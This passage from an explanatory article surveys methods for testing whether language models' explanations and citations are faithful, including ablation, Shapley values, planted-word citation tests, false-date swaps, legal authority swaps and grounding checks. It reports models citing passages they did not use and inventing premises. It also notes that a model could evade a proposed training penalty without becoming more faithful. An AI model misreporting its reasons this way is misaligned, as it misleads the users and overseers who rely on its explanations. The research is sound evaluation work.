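- *v*(A and B) = 1

Removing only the missed payments leaves the bankruptcy, and the model still denies the loan, so the effect is *v*(A and B) − *v*(B) = 1 − 1 = 0. Removing only the bankruptcy also has an effect of 0. If the explanation cites both, removing them one at a time makes both look like true but irrelevant premises, even though the model would have approved the loan with both removed.

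Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who visits both sunny Rome and a tanning salon. Either trip alone would have given her a tan. The usual "but-for" test, which asks whether the result would have happened without the cause, fails here because it leads to the odd conclusion that neither trip tanned her. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) states more formally that the test captures whether a factor was necessary for the outcome, not whether it was sufficient.

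One remedy is to remove both items together. In the loan case, this changes the probability of refusal by *v*(A and B) − *v*(nothing) = 1, which shows that the evidence mattered. But removing too much makes the result uninformative, because deleting the whole file would also change the answer. Researchers should therefore look for the smallest group whose removal makes a difference. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a definition of a cause from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that includes this requirement.

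Luo and colleagues use joint removal to change what a model relies on. They delete every concept from the prompt that the model's explanation doesn't cite, then ask the model again. Any unstated cause among the deleted concepts can't affect the new answer. On the bias questions, this cut the number of unstated causes for Qwen3.5-27B from 12 to 6. It did not help Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations cited different concepts each time, so new unstated causes replaced the old ones. The method also isn't designed to address idle premises, because everything the explanation cites stays in the prompt.

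Another remedy is to divide the credit using *Shapley values*, which come from the mathematics of cooperative games. Imagine adding the evidence to an empty file one piece at a time, in every possible order. Each piece gets credit for the change that occurs when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the general formula for *n* pieces of evidence:

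**φ(A) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with A) − *v*(*S*) ]**

The sum runs over every set *S* of evidence that leaves A out, and |*S*| is the number of pieces in the set. Two pieces of evidence can be added in two orders. The missed payments raise the probability of refusal from 0 to 1 if they come first and add nothing if they come second, so their Shapley value is ½. The bankruptcy also has a Shapley value of ½.

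The same logic applies to larger groups. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three AI agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, but by symmetry each has a Shapley value of 14/3.

Shapley values have a limitation too, since they don't distinguish this case from its opposite. In the opposite case, which Naudot and colleagues describe, the evidence affects the answer only when both pieces are present, and each piece again has a Shapley value of ½. The table compares the measures for three kinds of model.

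| | Refuses if it sees A or B | Refuses only if it sees both | Refuses if it sees A, ignores B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of A alone in an empty file | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of B alone in an empty file | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Shapley value of B | ½ | ½ | 0 |

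In this simple setting, a piece of evidence is truly idle only if its Shapley value is zero, as for B in the last column. Telling the first two columns apart requires another test, such as showing the model each piece alone. *TracLLM* (2025), which traces a model's output to passages in a long prompt, notes that testing each passage on its own works well when a single passage is enough to produce the output.

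The better tests require more computation. With *m* pieces of evidence, removing one at a time takes *m* + 1 runs, as *Jevidence* (2026) points out, while calculating exact Shapley values takes 2<sup>*m*</sup> runs, one for every combination. For the nine concepts in the cheerleader's case, removing one at a time requires 10 versions of the question, and exact Shapley values require 512. At 50 responses per version, the totals are 500 and 25,600 responses. Researchers can reduce the number of runs by randomly sampling the orders in which evidence is added. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which passages a prompt needs, found one-at-a-time removal reasonable when computing resources are limited but less suitable where accuracy and robustness matter.

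#### Cases that no combination of edits can settle

Sometimes two pieces of evidence could each have produced the answer, but only one did. Suppose a model refuses all women and checks credit records only for men (an example adapted from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*). If it refuses a woman who has bad credit, the refusal is due to her gender, so an explanation that cites her credit gives a true but irrelevant premise.

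Ablation can't reveal this. If researchers describe her as a man, the model checks the bad credit record and refuses anyway. If they improve her credit, it refuses because she is a woman. It approves her only if they change both. The model's answers follow the same pattern for the missed payments and the bankruptcy. Joint removal and Shapley values also depend only on the model's answer to each version of the file, so they come out the same in both cases.

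Halpern's definition separates them by holding an intermediate step fixed. In the woman's case, the model never ran a credit check, so none failed. If researchers hold that fact fixed and change her gender, the refusal disappears, which identifies gender as the cause. Doing this with a language model would require controlling part of its written reasoning or its internal activity, not just editing the prompt.

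A similar difficulty arises when a document's content is already in the model's memory, as in the Berlin example, because editing the prompt can't remove it from there. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts one-at-a-time removal to estimate which statements came from memory. Its rule attributes a response mainly to memory if removing each passage in turn never makes the response less likely. But two passages that repeat each other could produce the same result, so researchers would need to remove them together before attributing the response to memory.

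Claude 3.5 Sonnet's remarks about stereotypes may even describe a real reason for its refusal. The drug question was too ambiguous to answer anyway, so either concern might have been enough for the model to decline. The experiment shows that race and gender weren't necessary for the refusal, but it can't rule out that they contributed.

### Correlated evidence, unnatural edits and chance

Different parts of a prompt often point to the same fact, so a model may infer what researchers have removed. In the cheerleader's case, all three models cited her eating disorder in every explanation, but its measured effect on their answers was never above 0.04. Matton and colleagues doubt that it mattered so little. After they deleted the statement that she was anorexic, the question still said that she refused meals and called herself "a fatty", so a model could easily have worked out the diagnosis.

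Replacing a value avoids some of this problem, because the model is likely to use the value stated in the prompt instead of inferring one from other clues. Another option is to change the related concepts together, which Matton and colleagues leave to future work.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses a causal model of how the text comes about. When one concept is changed, the change spreads to whatever depends on it, and a language model then writes the new text. In a CV, for example, changing the gender might also change the career history. The paper presents three datasets built this way, covering disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence. Proprietary models were much less sensitive to demographic concepts than other models, probably because of post-training.

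Spreading the change measures all the effects of a concept, including its influence on other evidence. Matton and colleagues instead hold the other evidence fixed, because they expect an explanation to include what directly influenced the answer. Their approach is usually more relevant for testing a single cited premise, provided that the edit removes the information.

Edits can fail in simpler ways. Matton and colleagues checked samples of 50 edited questions and found errors in 6% of the bias questions and 10% of the medical ones. Some edits changed a concept in one sentence but not in another, and others accidentally changed a second concept. Luo and colleagues found that editing a description such as "the Latino teenager" could also rewrite the answer options, putting the same choice under a different option. They avoided this by calling the people Person 1 and Person 2 throughout.

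An edit can also change the answer because it looks strange. A model might react to the word "REDACTED" rather than to the loss of the information it replaced. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that redaction behaves much like other ways of masking text, but they accept that it could have affected their results. They recommend repeating the test with a neutral placeholder.

In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested models by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into sentences, which made the problem severe. They had a language model rate how natural the edited sentences were. Many of the top 20% still read oddly, so they kept only the top 5%.

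Chance can also make an edit appear to have an effect. With three possible answers and 50 responses to each version, probabilities estimated by counting would give an average KL divergence of about 0.04 even if the edit did nothing, as long as the model gave each answer reasonably often. Effects of a few hundredths are therefore hard to tell from zero. Counting also fails if an answer appears only after the edit, because the formula then divides by zero.

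Matton and colleagues deal with this by pooling information across questions. Their statistical model assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as social identities, have effects of similar size throughout a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. Luo and colleagues count directly from 30 responses to each version and replace KL divergence with the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability and can't exceed 1. For the nursing example it is 0.44, because 44% of the probability moved from one candidate to the other.

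Chance matters more for the redaction test, in which Afolabi and colleagues compared one answer before each redaction with one after it, at the models' default settings. Some answers might have changed on a second run of the original question, so the share of quotations that had any effect could be lower than 10%. It could also be higher because of redundancy.

Siegel and colleagues removed the randomness by always taking the model's most probable next word, so any change in the answer had to come from the edit. They evaluated 20,000 edits in each of three datasets. However, checking only whether the top answer changes misses smaller effects. An edit that cuts an answer's probability from 90% to 60% clearly influences the model, but the top answer stays the same.

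Noise can also stop Shapley values from adding up to the total effect. The calculation uses the same combination of evidence several times, sometimes adding its result and sometimes subtracting it. If researchers draw a new response each time, these results no longer cancel. Naudot and colleagues store the first result for each combination and reuse it. The values then add up, but an unlucky first response will still distort them, so this method doesn't replace collecting more responses.

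#### Longer explanations and larger models

The length of an explanation can also affect these scores. An explanation that repeated the entire question would mention every concept that influenced the answer, but also every concept that didn't. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Mentioning a word that had no effect counts as a false positive, which is much the same as a true but irrelevant premise. They found that differences between models with and without instruction training were often due to length. Longer explanations mentioned more of the words that changed the answer, but also more of the words that had no effect.

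They also found, across 62 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters, that larger models were more faithful. By contrast, the small Llama-3.1-8B scored highest, at 0.81, on Matton and colleagues' bias questions, but there were only 30 questions and the intervals overlap. The difference between the tests could also matter, because a random adverb is unlikely to trigger safety training, while a person's race or wealth may well do so. GPT-4o's explanations left out this kind of influence more than GPT-3.5's did.

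### Premises that are not in the prompt

All of these experiments start from evidence in the prompt, so they are well suited to testing for true but irrelevant premises. They can't remove an invented premise, because it isn't in the prompt. The list of concepts comes from the question, so it would never include a court judgment that a model had made up. Luo and colleagues instruct the second model to list only concepts that the text states explicitly. An explanation could therefore earn a high faithfulness score while citing several things that do not exist.

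Researchers can still test whether an invented premise affected the answer, but they have to intervene differently. If the model wrote its reasoning before the answer, they can delete or correct the invented statement in the reasoning and let the model continue. They can also add the true fact to the prompt. For the applicant whom the model wrongly described as unemployed, they would state clearly that he has a job and check whether the model now recommends approval.

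However, the result of adding a fact can be misleading, because a clear statement that someone has a job might help any applicant, even one whose employment the model had already identified correctly. A fair test would add the same sentence to files the model had read correctly and check whether the answer changes more often in the files it had misread.

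## Citations to sources the model did not rely on

Because a citation points to a particular passage, researchers can test it by editing the passages and checking whether the answer and the citation change.

As in the Berlin example, a citation can be correct and still mislead readers about where the answer came from, because the model may have answered from memory and cited a passage that happened to agree.

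In some systems, the model writes its answer first, and the system then looks for documents that support it. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing while writing, and found a consistent trade-off between how much of an answer has citations and how many of the citations are correct. Wallat and colleagues consider citations added afterwards unfaithful by design, since they can't reflect how the model produced the answer. A model that cites as it writes could be citing what it used, but nothing guarantees this. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found signs in one small model that citing relies on shallow matching of names and can run in parallel to answering.

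### Planting a few of the model's own words

If a model chooses citations by matching words, moving the words should move the citation. The planting test checks this in three steps:

1. The model answers a question from a few retrieved passages and cites them.
2. Researchers copy a few words from one of its statements and add them to a passage that it did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the question again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage.

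*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about the actor that mentions the role. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode called "Christmas with the Joker", mentioned neither Ledger nor the film.

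Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4. Passage 1 was still in the prompt and still supported the answer.

The test comes from the experiment in the published version of Wallat and colleagues' paper (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*). They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations. It answered real search questions using five passages from Wikipedia. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if the answer stays the same, adding irrelevant material should not affect a faithful citation. They planted words in three kinds of passage:

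| Where the words went | Answers that repeated the original statement | Cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

In one case, researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When the model named Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films, it cited the Nixon passage and two others.

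Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is the share of altered passages that the model cited in the condition where it did so most often, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. It also excludes about a third of the second answers, in which the original statement did not reappear, so there was no citation to compare.

### Checking what happens without the planted words

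A model might cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control, in which they leave out the planted words and keep everything else the same. They then subtract one rate from the other:

**Attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)**

The researchers prompted the model to answer only from the five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From one sentence of its answer, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and inserted them into one of the passages. They then had the model answer again, found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original sentence, and checked whether it cited the altered passage.

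Their main measure uses passages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. The control rate is zero by construction, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt exactly. The model always chose its most probable next word, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The whole measured rate is therefore attributable to the planted words.

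They also replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question and planted the words there. Because this changed two things at once, they ran a control with the unrelated passage but without the planted words. The four models in the study cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of questions were:

| Questions | Attributable rate, uncited passage | 95% confidence interval | Attributable rate, unrelated passage |
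|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.4–17.8% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 6.2–12.0% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 11.8–18.2% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 1.8–3.9% | 2.1% |

The citation followed the planted words about one time in seven on two datasets, but only about one time in 35 on RAGTruth. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and produces longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains the lower rate. They conclude that nobody should quote a rate from a single dataset as a property of a model.

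The control mattered most when they planted words in a passage that the original answer already cited for a different sentence. When they counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage 79% to 90% of the time. The control rate was 100%, because they had selected passages that the original answer cited. Subtracting the control rate gives attributable rates between −10.4 and −21.1 percentage points, so the high raw rate came entirely from how they chose the passages and is not evidence of post-rationalisation.

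When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. This artefact doesn't necessarily affect Wallat and colleagues' 55%, because their study also looked for citations attached to the original statement.

The gap between 57% and 14% may have more to do with the citation format. Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, and cited about three on average, so it could add the altered passage without dropping the original source. Khan and Bhuyan allowed one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could only be cited in place of the original. The two experiments also used different models and different ways of choosing the words, and nobody has separated these effects.

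### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train some models as search agents, which decide what to search for, read the results and answer. They often use *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, which rewards the model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. A model that learned to rely on its sources more might also cite them more faithfully.

Khan and Bhuyan tested this on three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Because all three started from the same model, differences in their citations should come from the additional training. The attributable rates for planting in an uncited passage were:

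| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Only one of the twelve differences from the original model was statistically significant, and it was a change for the worse. R-Search followed the planted words 3.0 percentage points more often on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8 points). Khan and Bhuyan attribute these results to the rewards, which depend on the final answer and, for R-Search, also on steps in the search. An agent therefore loses no reward for citing the wrong passage if its answer is right.

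With this sample size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely. But seven points is half the original model's rate on Natural Questions, where Search-R1's confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The training could therefore have nearly halved the rate there without the study detecting it. The intervals on RAGTruth are much narrower, so more than a small improvement is unlikely there.

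The agents also worked in unfamiliar conditions. To make the comparison fair, Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and turned off the agents' searches, so the agents couldn't search as they had learned to. Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. If it skipped the questions that were hardest to cite correctly, its rate would look better than it should. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the rewards, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning.

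*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a related weakness in three search agents, which answered accurately but often failed to integrate the evidence they had retrieved into their reasoning. The paper likewise attributes this to rewards that depend only on the outcome.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute because it needs no second model as a judge. However, the test always puts the planted words at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray words there, without becoming any more likely to cite what it used.

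### What a moved citation proves

A citation that moves to the cartoon shows that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites. The original citation is then weak evidence of where the answer came from, since the model might have chosen it by matching words too.

But this doesn't prove that the model ignored the article about Heath Ledger. It may have read the answer there both times and then cited the passage whose wording looked closest. Or it may have known the answer from training and used neither passage. The planting test can't distinguish these possibilities because the answer is "Heath Ledger" in every case.

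Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading. The altered passage does contain words planted from the claim, and the model is instructed to answer from the passages, so citing the altered passage could be a clumsy attempt to follow that instruction. In the Ledger example, a passage about the Joker now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which comes close to stating the answer. This reading is less plausible when "Carl Weathers" appears at the end of a passage about Nixon, because the name alone supports nothing. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how often each reading applies.

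Planted words might also change how the model reaches its answer. Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes this doesn't happen, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states.

A citation that does not move isn't strong evidence that the model relied on the source either. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may answer from memory and keep citing the passage containing that fact because it is still the best match. The 86% of citations on Natural Questions that did not follow the planted words therefore include an unknown number that were unfaithful from the start.

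### Changing the fact in the source

To find out whether a source influenced the answer, researchers need to change what the source says. Deleting the source often reveals little, because the model may already know the fact. *ContextCite* (2024), which traces answers to their sources by deleting sentences from the prompt, acknowledges that this method would identify no source in that case.

*Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether a model relied on the retrieved passages by changing a fact in them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge picked a number, such as a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, changed it to a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They concluded that the model had relied on the passages if it gave the false value, and on memory if it repeated the original one.

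For example, when the founding date of the Seljuk Empire was changed to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two passages for it, although 1037 no longer appeared in any passage. When the date of the first iPhone was changed to 1967, the same model answered 1967, and its citation was faithful even though the answer is absurd.

Across six small models, 1.2% to 15.7% of claims came from memory by this measure. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate generally rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims from memory, about as often as they did for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation does little to help readers distinguish the two.

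These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. It is reasonable for a model not to repeat an impossible date, and the model may still have used the passage when the date was correct. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradictory evidence, and regard the small changes as the best guide.

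The measure can also miss reliance on memory. In the original prompt, the passages and the model's memory agreed, so either could have been enough to produce the answer, like the missed payments and the bankruptcy in the loan example. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the false value for 191 of them. This shows that it usually followed the passages when they conflicted with its memory, but not which one it relied on when they agreed.

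Small leaks of the original numbers can also distort this test. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the numbers in the passages but not in their titles, so a model could read the original year in a title and appear to remember it. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

They also found that automated support checkers, which judge whether a passage supports a claim, did no better than chance at distinguishing claims from memory from claims taken from the passages. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with the models' claims. That explanation applies to ordinary use, in which memory and source usually agree, but not to the edited passages, where the cited passage contradicted the remembered value. Comparing the numbers would have worked well there. The cited passage contained the stated number in none of the 35 claims that Qwen2.5-7B took from memory,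 and in 96.5% of the cited claims that it took from the passages.

### Swapping the law in a legal question

A legal decision is supposed to follow from the authority it cites, such as a statute or an earlier case. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether models' verdicts depend on that authority. They kept the facts of each case the same, changed the authority, and checked whether the verdict changed. They used 30 cases for each comparison and seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, though not every model took every test.

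Suppose prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. In one version, the model might have to decide whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In the second, it would have to decide whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the law might well find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

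The main results were:

| Type of case | What the researchers changed | How often the answer changed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 8 to Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court | Whether the case is about criminal procedure, to whether it is about economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | One contractual obligation to another | 43.3–50.0% |
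| Choosing the holding of a US case | The name of a precedent to "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. But the prompt supplied the authority in the first three tests and told the models to name what they relied on, so these rates mostly show that the models followed instructions. They don't show how often a model would cite the right law unprompted.

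Some verdicts might change whenever the wording of the prompt does. To measure this, Sadhu and colleagues rephrased the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, which serves much the same purpose as Khan and Bhuyan's control. Rephrasing changed the verdict in 13.8% to 23.3% of cases across five models. Swapping the article changed it more often in every model, by 17 to 35 percentage points. The choice of law therefore seems to matter, although part of the measured effect is probably instability.

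Replacing the second article with a made-up authority that has no legal force changed the verdict in 10.0% to 51.7% of the human rights cases, and for two models it did so more often than the real swap. However, this is a poor measure of instability. A model that switches from "violation" to "no violation" may be right, since nobody can violate a law that doesn't exist.

### When an unchanged answer is right

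The same problem affects the main results, because two laws can lead to the same verdict. If the facts violate neither Article 8 nor Article 3, a model should answer "no violation" under both articles. A low rate of change therefore isn't necessarily bad, and a model shouldn't change its verdict every time.

In the confidentiality agreements, the correct answers to the two versions differed in 12 of the 30 cases, so a perfect model would have changed its answer 40% of the time. The models changed theirs slightly too often, 43.3% to 50.0% of the time, and not always in the right cases. Of the 13 answers Qwen3-8B changed, 8 were among the 12 that should have changed and 5 were among the 18 that should not have.

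Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which the correct answers differ, so that a model applying the law correctly must change its verdict:

| Type of case | How often the verdict changed when it should have |
|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | 50.0–66.7% |

This is the study's best evidence that verdicts often fail to follow the named authority, but a verdict could also stay the same because the model made a mistake, not because it ignored the law. Suppose a model considers each article separately and judges each one correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Its two verdicts will differ if it gets both right or both wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Llama-3-8B, which has the lowest rate in the table at 21.4%, answered only 48.1% of the main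 human rights questions correctly, so its verdicts probably reflect its legal ability as much as its faithfulness.

The samples are also small. The confidence intervals for individual models often span more than 30 percentage points, and the last row of the table is based on 10 to 12 cases per model. Most of the apparent differences between models could be due to chance. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, changed its verdict in 76.7% of the main Supreme Court cases but in only 40.0% of the human rights cases, so the results do not show a clear benefit from size.

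An unchanged answer is easiest to defend in the test where the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent. The model reads an excerpt from a US court decision that cites an earlier case, then chooses which of five statements gives the holding, the legal rule the excerpt cites that case for. The researchers found a precedent's name in 24 of the 30 excerpts and replaced it with "Doe v. Roe", without changing the rest of the excerpt or the five options.

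A careful lawyer would usually choose the same holding after this change, because the surrounding text still describes the dispute and the legal point, and the name mostly just identifies the case. Qwen3-8B's answer did not change in any of the 18 cases that the researchers could score, which is consistent with close attention to the excerpt. A changed answer might even be a bad sign, because it could mean that the model had recognized a famous case and was recalling its holding. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may be redundant, and they base their argument mainly on the other three types of case.

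The name could therefore be a true but irrelevant premise even if the model relied heavily on the legal reasoning around it. To test whether the model relied on that reasoning, researchers could make an edit like Abbas and colleagues' false dates. They would rewrite the excerpt so that a different one of the five holdings became correct, then see whether the model chose it.

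## Checking whether the cited evidence exists

Removing evidence from a prompt only makes sense if the evidence is there. A grounding check establishes whether it is, in four steps:

1. Split the explanation into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
2. Find the source each claim should rest on, such as the prompt, a retrieved document, a log of the model's tool use, an image or a public record.
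3. Judge whether the source supports the claim.
4. Report the share of claims that have support.

Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and explains: "The applicant missed three payments last year, is unemployed and has a court judgment for debt. The missed payments weighed most heavily." That makes four claims:

| Claim | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant missed three payments last year | Payment record | Supported |
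| The applicant is unemployed | Application form | Contradicted, because the form names a current employer |
| The applicant has a court judgment for debt | Public register of judgments | No entry for the applicant |
| The missed payments weighed most heavily | None | Impossible to check this way |

One of the three checkable claims has support, so the supported share is 33%. It would be 25% if the checker counted the fourth claim as unsupported, so two studies can report different scores for the same text. If the checker treated the first sentence as a single claim, that claim would be false and the score would drop to zero. Adding obvious truths to the explanation, such as that the applicant had asked for a loan, could also raise the score.

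A higher share of supported claims doesn't always mean many fewer faulty explanations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, gives results for conversations like those users had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response.

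If errors are independent and each of *n* claims has probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An explanation with 10 claims and a 5% error rate has a 40% chance of containing an error. If a new model cuts the error rate to 4% but writes 13 claims, the chance is 41%.

The supported share also ignores anything the explanation leaves out. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, used a measure that counts omissions as well. They studied Alpamayo-R1, an NVIDIA driving model that plans a path and writes an explanation for it, and compared the objects in its explanations with automatic labels of the objects around the car:

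**Entity fidelity = (objects both named and present) / (objects named, or present and relevant)**

If an explanation names a car and a cyclist, but the scene contains the car and a pedestrian, the supported share is 1/2 and the entity fidelity is 1/3. The model's entity fidelity averaged 35.3%. It named something that the labels did not contain in 25 of 282 runs (8.9%), and it left out a pedestrian in 94 runs. Some of those pedestrians may not have mattered, because the researchers counted anyone within 30 meters ahead or behind and 15 meters to either side. Software produced the labels, which cover only cars, people, trailers and trams, so some apparent mistakes could be errors in the labels.

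### Judging whether a source supports a claim

People can do the third step by hand, but large studies usually automate it with an *entailment model*. A text entails a claim if a reader who accepts the text should also accept the claim. The model takes a source and a claim and classifies the source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. For example, "The applicant has worked at a bakery since 2019" contradicts the claim that the applicant is unemployed, but neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the applicant earns too little to repay the loan.

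Sources that do neither need careful handling. A complete register with no entry is good evidence that there was no court judgment, whereas a bank statement that doesn't mention one proves very little. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*, built a checker that keeps these cases apart. It tests proposed changes to medical cases against published knowledge, including research papers, drug labels and treatment guidelines. The checker retrieves at most 24 passages and asks a small language model for one of three verdicts:

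- PASS, if the passages support the claims.
- FLAG, if the support is incomplete but nothing contradicts the claims.
- REJECT, if the passages contradict the claims.

Such a checker can fail if the search misses the right passage, or if the judge misreads a passage or accepts one that shares words with the claim but doesn't support it.

Acting on the verdicts doesn't necessarily help either. Han, Wang and colleagues used the proposed changes to prompt a second model to reconsider its diagnoses. That model answered 66.7% of 138 test questions correctly when they ignored the checker's verdicts, and 52.9% when they discarded every proposal the checker had rejected. Other settings also differed between the two policies, so discarding the rejected proposals may not account for the whole gap.

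A checker can also raise false alarms because its copy of the source is incomplete. OpenAI's tests flagged more facts as fabricated for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from the test conversations produced false positives. If a user gives a name and the test data omits it, a response that repeats the name could look like an invention.

Some large tests check claims against the web. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grading model with web access that looks for factual errors in GPT-5.2's individual claims. With browsing enabled, GPT-5.2 had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law and finance. Web searches can be used to check claims about the world, but not what one patient's chart contains or what one user typed.

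### Sources that do not exist and values that differ from the record

Different kinds of invented evidence have to be checked against different records. An invented reference is among the easiest to catch, since a reader can look for it in a library catalog or a database of papers. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do* reports figures from a researcher named Asai showing that GPT-5, without internet access, fabricated or muddled 39% of its citations, about half as many as GPT-4o.

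That figure includes both fabricated citations, which have no source behind them, and muddled ones, which may describe a real paper with the wrong authors or year. Rates also vary between studies. *From Hallucination to Scheming* cites earlier work in which models fabricated from 6% to over 90% of citations.

Internet access lets a model find real papers, but the reader still has to check that the paper supports the claim.

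A misread value is harder to spot because the source exists and usually contains many similar numbers. Han, Wang and colleagues give an example from intensive care. A model was predicting whether a patient would die in hospital, and its draft cited a mean arterial pressure of 56.2 mmHg as a reason to expect death. Doctors commonly try to keep this pressure, the average in the arteries over a heartbeat, at 65 or above, so 56.2 would suggest that the patient might be in shock.

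In the patient's record, the average was 79.1 and the latest reading was 92. The claim is therefore an invented premise, even though the model had the record and may have misread it. A checker has to compare the same statistic, because a record with an average of 79.1 could still contain a single reading of 56.2. Searching only for the number might then wrongly confirm the claim.

The check doesn't show that the patient would survive. The record also contained creatinine readings of 3.7, 3.7 and 3.6 mg/dL, which are high and can indicate poor kidney function. Han, Wang and colleagues wrote the case as a training example for a model that reviews evidence. In the example, the model is supposed to reassess the remaining findings before changing the prediction, and not to infer a diagnosis from the stable creatinine readings if the record doesn't contain it. Han, Wang and colleagues don't report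 how often models misread values like this, or whether correcting the pressure changed the prediction.

### Tool runs that never happened

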